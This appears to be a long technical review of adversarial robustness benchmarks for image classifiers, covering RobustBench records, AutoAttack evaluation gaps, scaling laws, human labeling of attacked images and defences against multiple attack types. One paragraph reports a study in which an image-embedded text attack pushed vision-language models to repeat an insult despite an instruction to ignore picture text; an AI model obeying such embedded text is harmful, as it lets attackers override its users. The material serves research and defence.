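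Evaluators adapted both APGD attacks with BPDA, which replaces the flattened step with a smooth one when computing gradients. The table compares the results on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists.

| Network and dataset | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
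| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seems to add between one and two points under AutoAttack, but under the adapted attack all three networks score lower than they did without MeanSparse. The leaderboard's automatic warning does not flag any of these entries as potentially unreliable.

Bunzel's figure of 75.3% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is MeanSparse's AutoAttack score, and the clean accuracies suggest that his top scores on the other three tests also come from MeanSparse. Using the best known scores instead lowers the CIFAR-10 record from 75.3% to 73.71% in ℓ∞ and from 87.3% to 84.97% in ℓ2. It also lowers the CIFAR-100 record from 44.8% to 42.66% and the ImageNet record from 62.1% to 59.68%.

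A larger error occurred in 2021 with a network containing a neural ODE, a block of layers that follows a differential equation. The network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, a score that would have remained the CIFAR-10 record until 2024. Evaluators then attacked it with perturbations computed on the ordinary network from which it was built, and its score fell to 64.20%, below that of the original network.

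### How much stronger attacks find

Of the 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 16 have a best known score below their AutoAttack score. The difference is at most 0.13 points for 11 of them, all conventional adversarially trained networks. For the other five, it ranges from 0.37 to 11.1 points. Four of these have an unusual component such as MeanSparse or a neural ODE, and the fifth combines two networks. AutoAttack therefore seems to measure conventional networks well, but it is less reliable for designs that alter the gradient. The remaining 82 models may not have been tested with a stronger attack.

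MALT, a 2024 attack, supports this view. It lowered the CIFAR-100 record from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image, and lowered another model's score by 0.06 points.

For a few models, proofs provide a further check on the AutoAttack score. The most robust MNIST network in the 2020 re-test scored 93.96% under AutoAttack and had a certified accuracy of 93.32%, so no attack could have lowered its score by more than 0.64 points. The gap between the two figures is similarly small for the five-layer CIFAR-10 network in the leaderboard's lower ranks. However, researchers trained both networks to be easy to verify, and no comparable proof exists for the networks at the top of the leaderboard.

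AttackBench ranks attacks instead of models. It runs each attack on networks of different designs, under the same limits, and plots the networks' robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. It then combines the results into one curve showing the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* explains how the area between an attack's own curve and this combined curve gives the attack's "local optimality".

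Suppose attack A leaves an accuracy of 70% at a budget of 4/255 and 50% at 8/255, while attack B leaves 65% and 55%. The combined curve takes the lower accuracy at each budget, 65% and then 50%. A comparison at 8/255 alone would rank A first, but A is five points above the curve at 4/255, and B is five points above it at 8/255. The method can show that an attack is worse than known alternatives, but it cannot find adversarial examples that every attack in the comparison missed.

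Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if another automatic attack consistently did better with a similar amount of computation. RobustBench still used AutoAttack in April 2026, and Gonçalves and colleagues wrote in June that researchers widely consider it the most reliable test.

### The CIFAR-10 record

The table lists the main steps in the record at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using RobustBench's best known scores. The first three models are older than AutoAttack, so their scores come from later tests. (The TRADES model also faced a marginally smaller budget of 0.031.)

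| Date | Robust accuracy | Network | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (PGD training) | 44.04% | WideResNet-34-10 | none |
| 2019 (TRADES) | 53.08% | WideResNet-34-10 | none |
| Late 2019 | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | real |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | real |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | real |
| Early 2023 | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
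| Late 2023 | 71.07% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

On 2 April 2026, the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks that model first. The paper's robustness scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's because it tested only a quarter of the images, so scores from other papers are not directly comparable with the leaderboard.

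The next table groups the models by the year of the publication that the leaderboard gives for them.

| Year | Best score by the end of the year | Gain in points | Models from that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | – | 1 |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 15.49 | 18 |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 6.34 | 25 |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.69 | 23 |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 0 | 17 |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 4.51 | 4 |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 2.64 | 10 |
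| 2025 | 73.71% | 0 | 0 |

The record rose by an average of 7.5 points a year from 2018 to 2021, by 2.4 points a year from 2021 to 2024, and not at all after that. The slowdown was uneven. The record rose by less than one point in the two years to the end of 2022, then by more than seven points in the next two.

Sampling error is too small to explain this pattern. All the models are tested on the same 10,000 images, so the difference between two models depends only on the images where one succeeds and the other fails. If there are 1,000 such images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.32 points. The 2.64-point gain in 2024 is far larger than that, but the 2023 increase from 70.69% to 71.07% amounts to only 38 images and could be partly due to chance.

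Researchers have also used the same test images for years and may have favoured methods that happen to suit those images. Croce and colleagues checked for this by attacking models on other versions of CIFAR-10, including a newly collected test set. Models with higher robust accuracy on the original 10,000 images tended to score higher on the other versions too, so the gains were not limited to the original set.

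### Progress without extra data, and on other datasets

The leaderboard's column for extra data covers only real images, so a model trained on 300 million generated images has the same mark as one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Their entries differ only in a note under the title. The rows below marked "CIFAR only" exclude models trained on additional images, whether real or generated.

| Test | Best score in 2020 | Highest score listed | Gain in points |
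|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any data | 65.87% | 73.71% (2024) | 7.84 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR only | 57.14% | 58.09% (2024) | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, any data | 36.88% | 42.66% (2023) | 5.78 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR only | 30.03% | 32.52% (2024) | 2.49 |
| ImageNet | 38.14% | 59.68% (December 2023) | 21.54 |

The CIFAR-10 record for models trained without additional images has risen only 0.95 percentage points since 2020. It had reached 58.04% by 2022, and the 2024 model classified just five more images correctly under attack. Two WideResNet-70-16 networks from the same October 2020 paper show the effect of data more directly. The one trained with extra real images scored 65.87%, and the other scored 57.14%.

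The quality of generated images matters as well as their number. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million synthetic images in 2021 scored 63.38%. In 2023, the same design reached 67.31% with 20 million images from a better generator.

The CIFAR-100 record has stood since 2023. Classifiers have to choose among 100 classes, and the record model classifies only 75.22% of unmodified images correctly, so the lower record does not necessarily mean that robust training works less well on this dataset.

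The ImageNet record started later but rose much faster. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) observed in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that researchers knew much less about adversarial training on ImageNet than on small images, and found that minor changes to the architecture and training scheme could have a large effect. The record rose from 47.60% in September 2022 to 59.56% in February 2023, with larger and newer architectures. It has risen by only 0.12 points since then on the list that comes with the RobustBench software, where the newest models date from 2024. RobustBench's ImageNet scores appear to come from 5,000 images, so that gain amounts to six images.

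### Why the record stopped rising

The simplest explanation for the lack of progress since 2024 is that the leaderboard has received no new models. In late 2020, RobustBench listed 45 robust CIFAR-10 models. It now lists 98, but none from 2025 or 2026. The leaderboard does not show whether researchers stopped submitting models or the maintainers stopped adding them. Either way, the unchanged record is not evidence that many teams tried to beat it and failed.

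The 40 models from 2021 and 2022 raised the record by 0.69 points in total, whereas four models from 2023 raised it by 4.51. A drop in submissions therefore cannot explain the earlier slowdown. A new source of training data mattered far more than the number of attempts.

Researchers still used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 to test the new training methods of 2026, though mostly on networks too small to beat the record. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, for instance, reports 50.45% for a ResNet18, which is 0.46 points better than the strongest earlier method of its kind and 23 points below the record. Such experiments can show that one method is better than another at a given size, and they take far less compute than training a record model.

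Cost probably explains part of this choice. The record model used six times as many synthetic images as its predecessors from 2023, and every training step includes an attack. The team also trained a smaller network, WideResNet-82-8, with 300 million synthetic images, and it scored 71.59%. Judging by the networks' depths and widths, the record model has between four and five times as many parameters, yet it scored only 2.12 points higher. A team using the same approach to beat the record would have to pay for an even larger experiment and could expect a small improvement.

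The leaderboard gives the best evidence of a limit for models trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Fifteen such models from 2021 to 2024 were trained with different losses, attacks and schedules, and the best of them improved on the 2020 score by less than one point. This suggests that current methods can't do much better with only 50,000 images. Higher robustness is possible with more images, since models trained on larger sets have passed 70%.

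For those larger models, it is much harder to infer a limit close to 73.71% from the leaderboard, because the record looked just as stuck at 66.56% before better image generators became available. The paper that set the current record does predict a ceiling, but it bases that prediction on experiments that varied model size and data systematically, which the leaderboard entries do not.

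## How high the score can go: scaling experiments and tests on people

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which reported the current CIFAR-10 record, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even if networks and training sets kept growing. They then tested people on the attacked images and estimated that human accuracy is also about 90%.

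### A formula for the loss

The team trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on seven sets of synthetic images. They measured the quality of each set by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. The best set had an FID of 1.65 and the worst 35.54. Each network trained on between 5 and 100 million images and saw nearly every image only once, so larger training sets added new images rather than repeats.

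All the networks used TRADES with ten PGD steps. The team measured their loss on CIFAR-10 test images attacked with 40 PGD steps, and fitted the results with the formula

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images.

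For perfect images, the fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Because the exponents are small, ten times as many parameters reduce the first term by only 42%, and ten times as many images reduce the second by 41%.

For an image set with an FID of F, the formula multiplies E by (1 + F)^0.16 and B by (1 + F)^−0.28. Worse images therefore raise the floor, and adding more of them helps less. The best set has an FID of 1.65, which raises the floor from 0.48 to 0.56.

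Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to networks trained on the best image set. They fitted the two quality exponents to networks trained on three other sets. The formula predicted the losses for two sets they left out of the fit. It fitted the worst set poorly, so they developed a more complicated formula that covers all seven.

### From the formula to the record

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. To keep the loss as low as possible as compute grows, a team should increase N and D at nearly the same rate, roughly doubling both when compute quadruples.

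By this standard, the record network from early 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of training it received. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, scored 0.9 points higher. The team then used more compute to train a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, with repeats, and it scored 73.71%.

To predict accuracy from loss, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

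$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

The table applies the published constants to five cases.

| Case | Size term | Data term | Floor | Loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record network, FID 1.65 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 0.695 | 73.6% |
| Ten times its parameters and images | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.561 | 0.639 | 77.8% |
| Unlimited size and images, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
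| 10³⁰ operations, perfect images | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.480 | 0.494 | 88.7% |
| Unlimited size and perfect images | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

These accuracies are for the 40-step PGD attack and tend to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack. The first row is close to the record network's actual score, even though the fit did not include that network. The second row would take a hundred times the compute and gain about four points.

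The last row gives the predicted plateau, the highest accuracy the formula allows even with unlimited resources. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, some 700 million times the compute used for the record network. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 H100 graphics processors. Their estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, is slightly above the plateau, so 10³⁰ operations would at best bring a network close to human accuracy.

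### How far to trust the plateau

The networks in the fit each used at most about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so a prediction for 10³⁰ extends the trend by more than nine orders of magnitude. The prediction also assumes perfect synthetic images, which are not available. With the best image set in the study, the predicted score levels off at about 84%.

The straight line used to convert loss to accuracy is another weak point. It fits the trained networks well (R² = 0.98), but the best of them had a robust accuracy of only about 71% by the formula. The line cannot hold everywhere, because it gives an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero. If the true relationship departs from the line above 71%, the plateau will be higher or lower than 90% even if the predicted loss is right.

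The existence of a plateau depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which takes the lowest loss at each level of compute and extends the trend as a power law without a floor. For 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the three methods give these results:

| Method | Predicted loss | Accuracy by the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 0.50 | 88.3% |
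| Main formula | 0.61 | 80.0% |
| More complicated formula | 0.63 | 78.5% |

The power law's prediction is already below 0.56, the main formula's floor for these images. The two formulas with a floor agree better with each other, giving plateaus of 89.8% and 86.8% for perfect images.

All the experiments used one dataset, one family of networks and one training method. A better method would have different constants and perhaps a different floor. On ImageNet, newer architectures helped raise the record quickly, so constants fitted to WideResNets may not hold for other designs.

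### Other scaling experiments

An earlier scaling law was far too pessimistic. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, losses and numbers of attack steps. Some also trained on a million synthetic images. The best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute roughly followed

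$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times(\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

with an R² of 0.76. Under this law, a thousand times more compute multiplies accuracy by 1.07, which would raise their best score from 60.1% to 64.4%. The record network scored 73.71% with perhaps 30 to 40 times the compute of their largest run, judging by the cost formula above. It had hundreds of times as many synthetic images, and the law has no separate term for data.

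Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that robustness improved faster with compute when they added synthetic images. Their whole curve may be too low, because a network that scored 63.58% in the original paper reached only 59.92% in their version with the same settings.

In a larger study, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured a different kind of robustness in 36 ImageNet models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks overlaid geometric patterns, pasted in objects or changed a picture's style, with no limit on the size of the change. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to have more training data, which makes the two effects hard to separate. None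 of the attacks searched for the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget, so the results are not evidence for or against a plateau at 90% on CIFAR-10.

Another option is to spend more compute when the model answers instead of when it trains. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which shares authors with the CIFAR-10 study, tested this on vision-language models. The researchers told each model to ignore any text in a picture, while a PGD attack tried to make it repeat an insult written in the picture. On a model with extensive adversarial training, the attacker's loss after 300 steps was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. On a model with less adversarial training, the instruction raised the loss only from 7.0 to 7.2, and on an ordinary model the attack succeeded despite the instruction. Extra compute at answering time therefore seems to supplement adversarial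 training rather than replace it.

### Testing people on the images that fooled the network

A floor in the loss could mean that some attacked images no longer show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. GPT-4 and three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unmodified versions.

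The paper's figure for human accuracy on all 10,000 images is 90.46%, or 9,046 images. The team reached it by adding the 7,371 images that the network had labelled correctly to the average number that people got right among the other 2,629:

$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000}=90.46\%$$

People were therefore right on about 64% of the images that had fooled the network. GPT-4 was right on 1,160 of them, or 44%.

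The calculation assumes that people would label all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, but nobody showed them those images. If people mislabeled 2% of those, the figure would fall to 89.0%. The figure also does not measure how robust people are to attack, because AutoAttack alters images to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might cause them to make more errors.

Some of the human errors were not caused by the attack. Accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the unmodified versions, which implies that people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unmodified ones. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the network also got 632 of these images wrong without any attack.

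The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. For instance, one attacked picture of a horse looked like a different animal. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

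Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score:

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000-727}=\frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273}=79.49\%$$

The same correction raises the human estimate to 96.46%. The correction slightly favours the network, because the team looked for invalid images only among the network's errors. If 200 of the 7,371 images the network got right were also invalid, leaving them out too would lower the network's score to 79.0%.

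*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports an informal test that found the same kind of shared error. A lecture audience saw two images attacked within the 8/255 budget and, choosing from a short list of classes, consistently picked the model's wrong labels. Because the test used only two selected images, it shows that people can make the same errors as the model but not how often they do.

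### Independent experiments on people

Results from three raters on the team that set the record are weak evidence on their own. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have run larger experiments, but none repeated this test.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people ImageNet pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern. Participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed the perturbations on ten ordinary networks, with a budget of 32/255. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but misaligned it with the picture.

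Most participants made more errors with the aligned perturbation than with the control: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. A later paper by some of the same researchers reports that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (Cohen's d = 0.66, a medium to large effect) among what appear to be the same participants.

Elsayed and colleagues also perturbed pictures that belonged to neither of the two classes people could choose from, such as an airplane altered to resemble a dog. People chose the class the attacker targeted more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see. But the experiment allowed perturbations four times the CIFAR-10 limit and eight times the ImageNet limit, and people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class.

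The later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), removed the time limit and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat.

| Comparison | Participants | Choices above the 50% expected by chance (95% interval) |
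|---|---|---|
| Picture of the class, altered to look more or less like it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Other picture, altered towards the class or with a mirrored perturbation | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Other picture, altered towards the class or towards a third class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The bias was reliable and grew with the budget. The average shift was only a few points, but it was so consistent across people that the standardised effect size was large (partial η² of 0.25 to 0.29). Participants answered an unusual question, such as which of two pictures of a truck looked more like a cat. Someone who picks one still knows that both show a truck, so the result does not mean that these perturbations make pictures invalid.

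Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed perturbations on robust networks, which had been trained against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 3. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Perturbations of the same size computed on ordinary networks had little effect.

This supports Bartoldson's explanation, since the record network is also adversarially trained. McDonald and colleagues saw the same pattern in vision-language models. To make an adversarially trained model label a football as a cube, the attack had to give the ball a more box-like shape, but noise-like changes were enough for an ordinary model.

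However, Gaziv's experiment allows much larger changes than the benchmark does. On a 224×224 photograph, an ℓ2 length of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 brightness levels per value, while the ImageNet test allows at most 4. The experiment therefore shows that robust networks can guide an attacker to changes that people notice, but it does not show how many benchmark images are invalid.

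### Do robust networks see as people do?

People and robust networks could make the same mistakes without recognising objects in similar ways, as an older dispute suggests. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that machines gave to many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and machines, which fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answers. They think participants made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

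In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, such as one that the first called a lion and the second a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers, with ten judgements per picture.

The four networks behind the pictures agreed with people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be close to 50%, because exactly one of the two networks behind each picture matched the human answer. A single network could still have matched people on most pictures, but none of the four did clearly better than the others. The majority vote of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

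The test of 17 other robust networks from RobustBench avoids this constraint because those networks were not used to make the pictures. Their classifications matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people more often. The pictures were not small changes to photographs, so these errors do not lower the networks' benchmark scores. But the results suggest that training for a higher score will not necessarily make a network classify images as people do.

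### How much of the gap is the test's fault

The record network fails on 26.3% of the test images. Of these failures, 727 are on invalid images (7.3 points) and 1,902 are on valid ones (19.0 points). If the failures are instead split by the average person's answers, 9.5 points come from images that people also get wrong and 16.8 from images that they get right. This suggests that the test may account for roughly 7 to 10 points of the gap and the network for 17 to 19. Up to 6.3 points of the network's share are ordinary errors that it makes without any attack.

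The test's share is the less certain of the two because it is based on tests with three people and includes some pictures that were unclear before the attack. It also depends on the network, since AutoAttack computes new perturbations for every model. A list of invalid images from one model would not apply to another, so Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that produce only images people can still recognise.

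Because of invalid images, a score near 90% may be the best possible on the present test for a classifier that agrees with people. If a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, as *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues, it could score close to 100%, but it would have to call some pictures "horse" that people see as a dog.

The network's share is better established, because people correctly labelled an average of 1,675 of the attacked images that the network got wrong, and this count does not depend on how they would have labelled the other 7,371.

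## Attacks outside the benchmark's rules

Even perfect robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would guarantee little about changes outside that budget. An ℓ2 perturbation is certain to fit within that budget only if its length is at most 8/255, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. Rotating or tinting a picture can change many pixel values by far more than eight brightness levels. Only experiments can show whether robustness carries over to such changes.

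### Models trained for one norm

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) trained one CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 and another against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5. It tested both with twelve attacks, most of which do not limit a norm of the pixel changes. StAdv moves pixels a short distance, ReColor shifts colours in a similar way across neighbouring pixels, and the elastic attack bends the picture smoothly. The snow attack adds snowflakes and searches for their most harmful brightness and direction.

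| Attack | Accuracy, trained for ℓ∞ | Accuracy, trained for ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| ReColor | 56.3% | 33.7% |
| Elastic | 51.0% | 45.1% |
| Snow | 36.8% | 24.6% |
| StAdv | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Worst of all twelve for each image | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The ℓ∞ network resists ReColor and the elastic attack about as well as it resists the attack it was trained on, but it has almost no robustness to StAdv. Its average over the twelve attacks, 48.7%, therefore overstates its robustness to an attacker who can choose the method.

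Making a network more robust to ℓ∞ attacks can make it less robust to others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. They scored each network against each attack by dividing its accuracy by the best accuracy of networks trained on that attack, then multiplying by 100. When they raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 brightness levels, the ℓ∞ score rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score for six other attacks (ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and the striped texture called Gabor noise) fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Training against ℓ2 perturbations gave an average of up to 50.7. Ordinary training gave 14.0, so adversarial training does help against attacks it did not include.

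The size of the attack also affects the result. One ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist the elastic attack when distortions were small but failed when they were larger. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which covers 32 attacks on 100 ImageNet classes, recommends testing a range of attack sizes and types.

### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. The types are ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, elastic, two attacks on JPEG-compressed images, and one that limits LPIPS. LPIPS is a distance computed from a neural network's features, and it matches human perception better than the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms do. The ranking leaves out rotations of the whole picture and overall changes of hue because they are much weaker; an attacker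 who shifts the hue, for example, can adjust only one number.

The benchmark's competitiveness ratio compares a model with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against the attack in question:

$$\mathrm{CR}=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the model}}{\text{accuracy of the specialist}}$$

If a model classifies 30% of attacked images correctly and the specialist classifies 60% correctly, the ratio is 50. The highest average ratio over all the attacks was 67.76, but the highest worst-case ratio was only 3.30. The specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the model with that worst-case ratio classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, which is worse than guessing.

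Some of these attacks are much stronger than the standard ones. The ℓ∞ budgets go up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, which may leave some pictures unclear even to people. The ratio partly corrects for this, because unclear pictures also lower the specialist's accuracy.

The model with the best average was trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with extra data. A model trained on ℓ2 attacks alone, with a million synthetic images, came close, with an average of 65.44. The model with the best worst-case ratio was trained on LPIPS attacks and classified only 72.5% of unmodified images correctly.

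Larger networks and more data raised the RobustBench record but did not solve this problem. In separate experiments with LPIPS training, a million synthetic images raised the average ratio to 69.14 and left the worst case about the same. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the networks became less robust to elastic attacks.

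### Training against several attacks

Kang and colleagues gained little by training networks on more than one attack. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the compute of ℓ2 training and raised the best six-attack average only from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining ℓ∞ with ℓ1 gave worse results than ℓ1 alone.

Because no list of attacks can include those not yet invented, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers should also judge a defence by how quickly it recovers from new ones. Their definition of "adversarial resilience" allows a higher error rate when a new attack appears, but an updated model must bring the rate down to the limit for known attacks within a set time, without losing robustness to older attacks or clean accuracy.

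Continual robust training is an attempt to do this. Dai and colleagues (2025) started with a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 attacks, then added StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor in turn, training for ten more epochs each time. When they trained on only the newest attack, the network lost robustness to the earlier ones. Training on StAdv lowered its accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%, and training on ℓ∞ then lowered its accuracy against StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%.

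To reduce forgetting, they added a penalty to the loss:

$$L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\max_{x'}\big\|z(x')-z(x)\big\|_2$$

Here x′ is an attacked version of the image x, z denotes the logits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The team proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the logits. If neither can move them far, both losses stay close to the loss on unmodified images. With the penalty, the two drops in accuracy shrank from 24.3 to 7.6 points and from 43.3 to 14.2 points.

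The table compares ways of covering all four attacks. In the fourth column, an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over four attacks | Correct under all four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four from the start, using the worst for each image | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| All four from the start, one at random per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
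| Added in turn, newest attack only | 90.4% | 42.3% | 2.5% | 16.1 |
| Added in turn, using the worst known attack for each image | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| Added in turn, one known attack per batch, with the penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

The penalised network has the highest average accuracy, but the network trained on the worst known attack for each image classifies slightly more images correctly whichever of the four attacks is used, and it took the same total time. The penalty helps most in the first stage, before the new attacks appear. A network trained only on ℓ2 attacks classified 31.3% of images correctly under all four attacks with the penalty and 1.2% without it. The three later rounds of training raised the 31.3% by less than four percentage points.

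Covering more attacks also lowers accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. The final penalised network classifies 36.4% of images correctly at the standard ℓ∞ budget, about 15 percentage points below the network trained for ℓ∞ alone. On CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on all the attacks from the start gave better results than adding them one at a time.

### Noise, blur and weather

Unlike adversarial attacks, common corruptions such as random noise, blur and weather effects aren't designed to fool a particular model. A model that is truly robust at 8/255 also resists all random noise within that budget. But blur can turn a black pixel mid-grey where it borders a white shape. That is a change of about 128 brightness levels, or 16 times the budget, so robustness to such corruptions has to be tested separately.

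A model that copes with random fog and snow can still fail when an attacker optimises the fog or snow against it. Kang and colleagues compared the two and found that the random versions had little effect, while the optimised ones caused confident errors. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than those in heavy random snow.

Training on random image changes can still help somewhat against unforeseen attacks. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of simple random changes, raised a ResNet-50's average score across six attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. The network's ℓ∞ score rose only from 2.7 to 6.1, so AugMix does not replace adversarial training.

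### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random change leaves a correct answer correct. For an image x with label y, it is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=P_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where δ is random noise of a stated kind and size. For many uses, a very small chance of failure is acceptable, and this measure shows how small the chance is.

Suppose noise moves each pixel value up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, and a model mislabels a picture only if ten particular values all go up. Random noise raises all ten on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tries, so the picture's probabilistic robustness is 99.9%. An attacker can raise those ten values and succeed every time. If every test picture were like this, the model would score 99.9% under random noise and 0% in the worst case.

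In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of robustness for 229 models on seven datasets. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniformly random and changes each pixel value by up to 0.03 (close to 8/255) or 0.12. The noise scores cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise score, 0.03 | Noise score, 0.12 | AutoAttack accuracy |
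|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% |

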